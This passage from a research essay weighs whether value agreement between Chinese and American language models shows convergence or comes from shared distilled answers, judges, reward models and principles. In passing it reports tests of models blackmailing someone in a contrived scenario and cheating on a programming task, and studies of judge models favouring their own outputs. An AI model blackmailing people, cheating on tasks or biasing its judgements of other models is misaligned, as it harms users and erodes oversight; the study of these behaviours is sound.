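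Number sequences may also be a poor stand-in for coding transcripts. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which a trait passed between model families through natural language. Coding transcripts contain a lot of natural language, including explanations, warnings and decisions about whether to ask permission before deleting a file. On the other hand, a liking for cats is very different from a view about euthanasia. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preference transfer couldn't establish whether the student had acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept, so a student that often says "owl" may not favour owls more broadly.

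### Two experiments on Gemini

Distilled answers often enter training through SFT, so their influence depends on how much SFT shapes the finished model. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SFT seems to affect its finished Gemini models a great deal. The team took pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them Gemini's usual SFT, and compared them with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task. The team also scored responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. On most safety-relevant properties, the SFT-only models were very similar to the finished ones.

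The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini, and that many of the behaviours its automatic raters flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model had both. In Olmo 3, by contrast, DPO changed the ranking of values after SFT. Still, if Inkling resembles Gemini in this respect, the reinforcement learning that followed its SFT may not have erased what the model learned from Kimi.

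A second post from Google DeepMind that month separated the influence of the teacher from that of the prompts. The researchers fixed 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's own data, with answers from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They then measured three unwanted traits of Gemini:

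- doubting that the year is 2026, tested with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year;
- blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario;
- expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong, rated from 0 to 10.

The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the answers came from Olmo's data. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores on these two traits also moved toward the teacher's. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers. An American base model thus took on some behaviour from Chinese teachers, although the prompts were an ordinary mixture not chosen to teach it. The team doubts that subliminal learning is the cause, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights.

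Filtering mostly failed. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced date confusion, and the reverse combination removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect in either case. The same thing happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. Milder examples of the trait may remain in the data, or the model may infer from the other answers what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, but the team couldn't tell which.

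These results are preliminary and cover only three traits, one of which, a mistake about the date, is hardly a value. Olmo's low blackmail score may also reflect a lack of ability, since Olmo almost never identified the opportunity. Still, the failure of filtering suggests that deleting examples that mention morality may not remove this confound. A better test would keep the prompts and replace the answers with those of an unrelated teacher model.

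Anthropic, by contrast, reports that skills spread from distilled data to subjects the data barely covers, but that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer. If this is right, a student model could learn Claude's coding skills without its refusals, and distilled coding data would explain less of their agreement about avoiding harm. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and a model can lack Claude's refusals and still rank outcomes much as Claude does. Coding data can plausibly carry some values between separately pretrained models, but none of these experiments measures how much of the agreement on questions like divorce it could explain.

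### Why direction and date matter

Suppose a teacher model and a student model trained on its outputs both answer that euthanasia is justifiable. Their agreement is one observation if the student copied the answer, and two if it would have given that answer anyway. Usually nobody knows which is true, so the pair should count as more than one observation but fewer than two. The count should be closer to one when the student was trained on general conversation than when it was trained only on code, and closer still when the two models share base weights.

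When one model's outputs or weights are used to train another, only the recipient becomes weaker evidence of convergence. If DeepSeek trains on Claude's answers, this doesn't affect Claude's values, so Claude is as good a source of evidence as it was before. The direction of the link also limits which similarities it can explain. American outputs in Chinese training data could help explain why Chinese models answer like Americans, but Kimi's contribution to Inkling could not, since it can only make Inkling more like Kimi.

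A model can't learn from answers written after its training ended, so dates matter. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the activity OpenAI links to Moonshot began on 1 July 2026 and peaked on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the exchanges at the peak came too late to shape that release, though they could affect its successors. Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the models that Alibaba trained with Claude's help, but the experiments of Bladon and Bent and of Bhatia and colleagues used earlier versions, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

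A model trained before the contact is therefore better evidence. DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, months before the earliest date the US agencies give for the alleged campaigns. It was one of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues found to answer more like Americans, which suggests that those campaigns are not the whole explanation. But the agencies' wording is "at least late 2024", so the campaigns may have started earlier, and DeepSeek-V2 could have learned from ChatGPT's answers on the web in any case. Ruling that out requires a model from before November 2022, such as PanGu-α, which Huawei trained mainly on Chinese text in 2021. But models of that age are much less capable and would answer a questionnaire erratically. This makes the reasoning hypothesis especially hard to test, because the most capable models are also the most likely to have learned from each other.

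Researchers could partly control for this by comparing a company's last model before the contact with its first model after it. If similarity to Claude rose from 0.70 to 0.85 while similarity to Gemini stayed at 0.70, Claude's answers would be a likely cause. If similarity to Claude was already 0.85 before the contact, the contact couldn't have caused that similarity.

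## Shared judges and shared written principles

A company can make its model more like a competitor's without training on any of that model's answers. Its own model writes the answers, the competitor's model judges them, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

A training method such as RLHF or GRPO specifies what to do with scores, not which judge produces them, though the two are easily confused because the method can't run without scores. In the example about obeying parents over marriage, two models start with opposite leanings. After RLHF, they agree about 95% of the time if their judges prefer the same answer and about 2% of the time if their judges prefer opposite ones. The shared use of RLHF is therefore no evidence about the models' values, but rewarding what the same grader likes is strong evidence.

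### From human raters to GPT-4

The first judges in RLHF were people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for its 2022 instruction-following model, and any two of them agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Two companies could share judges by hiring the same contractors, but the sharing is easier to see when they train on the same public dataset of people's choices.

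Human ratings are expensive, so developers began to use models as raters. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the preference dataset *UltraFeedback* this way. For each of 63,967 instructions, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant.

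None of these scales measures political views. Yet when Bhatia and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, the models' support for action on climate change rose by as much as 0.27. Perhaps GPT-4 gave supportive answers higher marks for truthfulness, and those marks may have been justified. Either way, a judge can pass on a political opinion through its scores for other qualities.

GPT-4's preferences partly overlap with people's. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores alone, and it predicted which of two answers people preferred with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Guessing would give 50%, and human raters don't always agree. So two companies that both use GPT-4 as a judge share some preferences they might also have got from separate groups of people, and some that are particular to GPT-4.

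Most of the institutions behind UltraFeedback are Chinese, including Tsinghua University and Tencent. The American company Hugging Face used it for Zephyr in 2023, and the Chinese company ModelBest used it as the main preference dataset for MiniCPM in 2024. The same American judge therefore influenced both models.

### The base model inside a reward model

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original model's leanings can survive this training. The study covered ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. For questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and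 "friends", and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values.

The team also compared words from five moral categories, but only care showed the same clear reversal. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two groups had the same direction whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those results may reflect which words each model scores highly in general more than its values.

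*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found differences between similarly trained reward models. In one case, a developer had used the same preference data to train one reward model based on Gemma and another based on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

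Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With one dataset, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured relationship words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based one persisted with the most data they tried.

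Two companies that train reward models on the same dataset therefore don't necessarily have the same judge. Their judges have more in common if they also start from the same base model, and Qwen is now a common base. The developers of Rufus-Air, for example, scored answers with a reward model built on Qwen3. The evidence is limited to one-word answers, however. The paper infers the effect on finished assistants from the highest-scoring words, and doesn't show that an assistant trained with a Qwen-based judge gives different advice about divorce.

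A company that uses someone else's reward model can't easily instruct it to apply different values. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models chose more accurately when given a description of a user's values or preferred style, but even the best setting remained over 25% below the ideal.

### Rubrics and leaderboards

A language model can also grade answers directly against a rubric, a written description of what a good answer contains. Anthropic says that some of the 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek were such grading tasks, which made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If the attribution is right, DeepSeek could have trained a model on Claude's preferences without copying Claude's sentences, and comparing the two models' wording might not reveal the link.

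How much this affected values depends on the rubrics, which Anthropic didn't publish. The grader's opinion matters much more when judging whether an answer is respectful than when checking whether a calculation is correct. In the other direction, the American Olmo 3 team used a Qwen3 model to score answers to general chat prompts.

Public leaderboards are a less direct kind of shared judge. On LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 judges pairs of answers to 805 questions. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one that ranks highest is selecting for the judge's preferences, even though the leaderboard doesn't change any model's weights. If competitors do the same, they all select for the same preferences. Since most leaderboard questions ask for help with a task, the effect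 is probably larger on tone and willingness to answer than on opinions on topics such as euthanasia.

### How strongly judges pass on their preferences

Models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, judges ranked answers from their own model higher than other judges ranked the same answers. No physicians checked the answers, so some of this preference may have been deserved. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same possibility for judges that favour models from their own family, but cites a study that still found this bias after adjusting for quality.

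This matters for convergence because a judge that favours text like its own will reward a student model for resembling it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for a related bias in judges whose answers were used as training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of a Mistral and a Qwen base model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using each pair's two teachers as judges.

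Their score measures how far each judge favours its own student. Suppose that GPT-4o prefers its student's answer in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers its own student's answer in 60% of the same comparisons. Each student then wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. The teacher's figure is a fifth above that average, so the score is 20%. These are the actual scores, averaged over two benchmarks:

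| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Two judges with the same preferences will pick the same winners, and the score will be zero however strong those preferences are. The scores near zero therefore don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were impartial. Two companies that used these two models as judges might have had something close to a shared judge without knowing it.

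Most of the leakage in this experiment came through example answers rather than judging. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a Mistral model on human-written data, then used GPT-4o or Gemini only to choose between pairs of the student's own answers for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student was trained on example answers. This is possibly because two answers from the same model often differ little, so the judge has less to choose between. A shared judge may therefore be a weaker confound than distilled answers, at least over one short round of training.

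Much of the leakage was also stylistic, since rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, which raises concern about moral questions, but the experiment didn't test whether students adopted their judges' moral views.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's hidden preferences can pass to a small model trained only on the judge's scores. They detected no such transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

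### Judges that resemble one another

Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a separate opinion. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

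κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Take two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so *c*_exp is 0.653. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

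The team had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered academic questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

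In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, to reduce the influence of distillation and continued training within a company. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which fits the idea that shared example answers or judges caused it, but doesn't prove it. The questions all had correct answers, so it is very uncertain whether the trend extends to values. If it does, the best available judges may be poor substitutes for independent graders. On moral questions, researchers would need a different estimate of chance agreement, perhaps based on how popular each answer is.

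### Helpful, honest and harmless

Written principles are harder than judges to classify as method or content. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless", and developers now often treat the phrase as part of the standard training method. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, for example, describes a stage of reinforcement learning intended to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. The phrase is still content, since a developer could run the same algorithm with "loyal, pious and obedient" instead.

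Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) explain that these documents shape the automated training signals and also guide the people who rate answers.

Developers borrow principles from one another too. The constitution Anthropic published in 2023 drew on rules DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, as well as on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A published constitution is available to every other developer, including those in China.

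### China's core socialist values

Some written principles differ between the two countries. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies offering such services to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of 12 values that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. They also require companies to write clear rules for the people who label their training data, so the government's principles can reach the human judges. American companies face no equivalent rule.

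The measures also overlap with American ideas of harmlessness, since they require companies to prevent discrimination and to avoid endangering people's physical and mental health. A Chinese model's refusal to insult an ethnic minority could come from either source.

Haslett and colleagues found no significant difference between Chinese and American models on the loyalty questions of their moral survey, where a general increase in patriotism caused by the measures might have appeared. *Following the Whispers of Values* tested models' support for what appears to be the official list of values, and Alibaba's Qwen showed the weakest support of four models for most of them. Perhaps companies comply mainly by controlling what their models say about politics. That would explain why Chinese models follow official positions on human rights but answer questions about casual sex much as American models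 do.

### Where shared principles stop producing agreement

A shared principle can explain agreement between models only in cases where the principle settles the answer. Zhang and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer access, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. The team compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scoring each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, the models split much more sharply, with some favouring the value and others opposing it.

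These figures don't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary use, because the team designed the requests to be difficult. Claude models also did most of the scoring, and the values came from conversations with Claude. The four companies don't all use the same principles, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between their documents.

A test of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification avoids this last problem. On the requests where models disagreed most, all five violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Many of these cases exposed contradictions or vague wording in the specification. For example, it tells models to assume good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, and these rules conflict when a user requests risky material that has a plausible research use.

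Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the same specification differently. When they judged whether answers complied with it, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sharing a document therefore links two models less closely than sharing a judge, because the judge also supplies the interpretation. When two models agree on a case that their common principles leave open, the principles alone can't explain the agreement. It could come from a shared judge, shared example answers, shared pretraining text or similar reasoning. The study included no Chinese models, so we don't know how often they would agree with American ones.

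### Would any developer choose "harmless"?

Someone who believes in convergence could object that any company selling an assistant to the public will want it not to hurt customers, and would have written a similar harmlessness principle even if Anthropic had never published one. This is plausible. All twelve models in the stress test refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming, and Chinese regulators and American companies both prohibit discrimination.

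If the objection is right, the general aim of avoiding harm is a mechanism, but only for the hypothesis that commercial developers' needs make their models' values alike. It is still a confound for the reasoning, method and human-record hypotheses, which attribute the likeness to other causes. For the forecast, the aim is a reason to expect continued agreement, since companies will probably keep wanting harmless products.

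Models can still interpret harm differently. In the stress test, Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, and usually explained their concerns and suggested alternatives. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusals without an explanation. Grok 4 was more willing to answer requests that other models treated as harmful, such as writing dark comedy about suicide. These companies presumably all want to avoid serious harm, so that aim evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

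Researchers can look for copying in cases where developers could reasonably make different choices. Suppose they found ten borderline requests, such as how to fast for a week, for which refusing and helping were equally defensible. If two developers had decided independently, with even odds on each request, their models would match on all ten about once in 1,000 times. A perfect match would suggest that one developer had copied the other's guidelines, examples or judge, or that both had copied from a third. Real odds wouldn't be even, since most cautious companies would probably refuse the same requests. Researchers would first have to estimate the odds from developers with no known connection.

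To separate the aim from the interpretation more directly, researchers could ask several teams in China and the United States to write guidelines for a harmless assistant without consulting existing ones. They could then train copies of one base model, each with a judge that follows a different team's guidelines. If the copies gave similar answers about euthanasia and corporal punishment, the general aim would be enough to produce that agreement, at least from that base model. If the copies differed while today's Chinese and American models agree, a copied interpretation would be a more likely explanation for today's agreement.

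## How far each shared input should reduce the weight of agreement

Shared documents, borrowed answers and copied guidelines all make agreement weaker evidence of convergence. To estimate how much weaker, researchers first have to subtract the agreement on questions that almost anyone would answer the same way.

### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report almost perfect agreement between American and Chinese models. They collected 3,000 Reddit requests for advice on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, language models wrote possible actions expressing ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition. The team arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Five American and five Chinese models answered all the questions, except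 Grok 4, which answered a tenth of them. Each model's profile lists how often it chose each of the ten values, and the profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00.

The team also tested 47 Americans, whose correlations with one another ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so the models look very uniform in comparison. But the average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile, which suggests that the questions themselves favour certain values. In one question, a parent complains that an ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. One option is to meet and go over their agreement again, and another is to remind the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Many people who care about tradition would still choose the meeting.

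The models' choices correlated at only 0.32, on average, with their answers to a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Their choices therefore resembled one another far more than they resembled the models' own stated values, as we would also expect if the options largely determined what the models chose.

The variation among people is also partly noise, so the real differences between them are probably smaller than the correlations imply. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance alone would typically move each share in a profile by about 3 percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point for a model that answered 15,000. People also saw different samples of questions, and when a question came up again with its options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

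Two models can also have similar profiles but make different decisions. Suppose two models independently choose among four options on each question, both with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their profiles will be the same over many questions, but they will pick the same option only 30% of the time. A correlation of 0.99 between profiles therefore doesn't mean that the models made the same choice in 99% of dilemmas.

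All the human participants lived in the United States, so we don't know how Chinese people would have answered. If the average Chinese profile also correlated with the American one at 0.99, answers to these questions would provide almost no evidence about convergence. If it correlated at 0.6, we would need to explain why the Chinese models were so close to Americans. Huang and colleagues attribute the uniformity to alignment training, but they didn't test any base models.

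Researchers who know how often people agree on the same questions could use that rate as the expected agreement in a correction like Goel and colleagues' κ. If two models agree on 90% of questions, and a randomly chosen Chinese person and a randomly chosen American agree on 85%, the corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.33.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The choice of baseline is also the main issue in a dispute about how similarly models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between them. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.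 DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-max (0.82). The team suggested shared data pipelines or contamination from model-written text as possible causes but did not test either.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, though they note in a caption that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline is far too easy to beat because answers to different requests don't share a topic. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

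| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 (median) |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) |
| Same request, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 0.81 (mean) |

With the new baseline, the excess similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o falls from about 0.70 to about 0.10. The comparison is rough because it mixes means with medians and the two teams used different sets of requests. The remaining 0.10 may also be too high, because the new baseline excludes cases where two unrelated writers happen to think of the same metaphor.

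Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some effect survives. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for answers to the same request, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times as high. But the 61.2% comes from their test of how much single models repeat themselves, so this ratio doesn't measure similarity between different companies' models.

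A better measure of how distinguishable the models are is the number of models, out of 25, that wrote at least one of the 50 most similar answers to a request. Jiang and colleagues found an average of about eight. The number would be one if every model wrote distinctively, and about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable.

Neither team has a human baseline. In the re-evaluation, 80.5% of the answers about time used the river metaphor, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Both studies examine ideas and wording rather than values, but they show how much an estimate of agreement can depend on what the answers are compared with.

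### Agreement that the study itself produces

Researchers can introduce shared inputs of their own. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote all the answer options, and both were among the ten models tested. GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models also screened the Reddit posts for suitability. Huang and colleagues checked four models and found that none systematically preferred the options written by either GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5. This check would not detect a habit the two models share. If both made the benevolent action sound sensible and the power-seeking one sound crass, models from both countries, like most people, would avoid the power-seeking option.

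Using a model to score answers can also hide differences. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), models graded other models on multiple-choice questions. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A study of values that uses one model to sort free-text answers into "supports", "opposes" and "neutral" has a similar weakness, since the scorer may put two different opinions in the same category. Having people score a sample of the answers would show how often this happens.

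Long lists of values can also inflate agreement between models if a shared tendency to refuse requests affects many of the values listed. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately.

### Updating on agreement

Suppose someone gives the reasoning hypothesis a probability of 0.30, then learns that a Chinese and an American model agree about smacking children. Suppose also that the models would agree with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis were true and 0.2 if it were false. (These numbers are invented.) The agreement is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4, from about 0.43 to 1.71, which raises the probability to 0.63.

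Now let *c* be the probability that shared content forces the two models to agree, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If it doesn't force them, the earlier probabilities apply. Then

P(agree, if true) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8

P(agree, if false) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2

With *c* = 0.7, these are 0.94 and 0.76. The ratio falls to 1.24, and the agreement raises the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.30 to 0.35.

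The table gives the result for other values of *c*. The discount is the percentage reduction in the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm is a natural measure of evidential weight because the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

| Probability that content forces agreement (*c*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after agreement | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0% |
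| 0.3 | 1.95 | 0.46 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 0.35 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 95% |

The discount rises quickly. Content that forces agreement on only three questions in ten already removes about half the weight.

Disagreement keeps its full weight, because it can happen only when the shared content does not force agreement. With *c* = 0.7, its probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it is false. The ratio is 0.25, the same as with no shared content, and the probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.30 to 0.10 in both cases. But shared content makes disagreement rarer, reducing it from 62% of questions to 19% in this example.

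A shared training method that favours neither answer does not change these probabilities, so the ratio for agreement stays at 4. A method that amplifies existing leanings could change them, but comparing each model's most frequent answer removes much of that effect.

The value of *c* depends on the hypothesis, because the three questions for classifying shared inputs determine which inputs to include. The reasoning hypothesis has more confounds than the human-record hypothesis, so the same agreement could have *c* = 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.

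If several shared inputs act independently, the probability *c* that at least one of them forces agreement is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each one doesn't. For example, if shared documents force agreement with probability 0.4, distilled answers with 0.2 and a shared judge with 0.2, then *c* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.62. If all three act mostly on the same questions, *c* is closer to 0.4. Adding the probabilities would give 0.8, because it counts the overlaps more than once.

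Agreement on an easy question is weak evidence because it is likely even if the hypothesis is false. Almost any two models would agree that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so the probability of agreement might be 0.99 if the hypothesis is true and 0.97 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02 before any discount, so discounting for shared training makes little difference.

Nobody has measured *c* for finished Chinese and American models, but existing experiments suggest a rough order:

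- Shared example answers deserve a very large discount on the questions they cover. Liu and colleagues moved copies of one base model from 0% to 99% Democratic answers by changing only the examples.
- A shared judge probably deserves a smaller discount after a short round of training. In the experiment on preference leakage, using a model only as a judge produced a much weaker bias than training on its answers.
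- Shared written principles deserve less again, unless the companies also share a judge to interpret them. Three leading models that read the same specification often disagreed about what complied with it.
- Shared pretraining text could deserve almost any discount, since no experiment has separated identical documents from a common culture.
- A shared algorithm deserves little or none unless someone shows that it favours particular values.

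### How many models are twenty models?

Twenty agreeing models seem much more persuasive than two. To see how far shared inputs reduce the number, suppose that each model's answer is a measurement of some common quantity, with an error of variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of *n* answers is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent answers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

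*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, 20 models count as 4.2 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.8 they count as 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

The formula assumes that all the errors have the same variance and that every pair of models is equally correlated, or at least that the average correlation is a fair summary. ρ is the correlation between the models' *errors*, not between their answers. If a convergence hypothesis were true, 20 separately built models might all give the same answer because of it. Setting ρ to 1 because they agree would count them as one model and discard the evidence.

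When questions have correct answers, researchers can directly measure how often models make the same error. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Among the 349 models on that leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. Models with neither in common therefore still showed most of the above-chance agreement. Shared web text could explain this, but so could wrong options tempting enough to fool people too.

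Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only about 2.6. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the count to 1.93. DeepSeek-V3's errors were among the most similar to the rest of the panel's, so including a Chinese model did not by itself add an independent opinion.

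As a human baseline for this task, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for models. Difficult sentences may explain the correlation between people, but the models' higher correlation has some additional shared cause.

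Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. This matters for the reasoning hypothesis because it shows that reasoning can make models' answers more alike without making them more accurate. Agreement that grows when models think for longer could reflect the same problem.

Other measurements of the effective number vary with the task and the definition of error:

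- *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges counted as about 2.6. Here, unlike in Kohli's panel, choosing a different family clearly helped.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three models count as about 1.2. However, each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even unrelated forecasts would therefore have correlated errors.
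- Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as about two when an answer was simply right or wrong. When the measure also took account of which answers people had chosen and how often, the same models counted as 2.3 to 3.8, and a measure of how varied their errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5.

If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 also applied to values, the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested would count as about 2.4 independent models. This figure is a guess, because judging sentences is very different from judging euthanasia, and computing errors for values requires first deciding which values are correct. Researchers could instead measure how much a shared input raises the correlation between models when everything else differs.

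Applying both this reduction and the full discount from *c* would count the same shared inputs twice, because each already allows for them.

### Two studies that found disagreement

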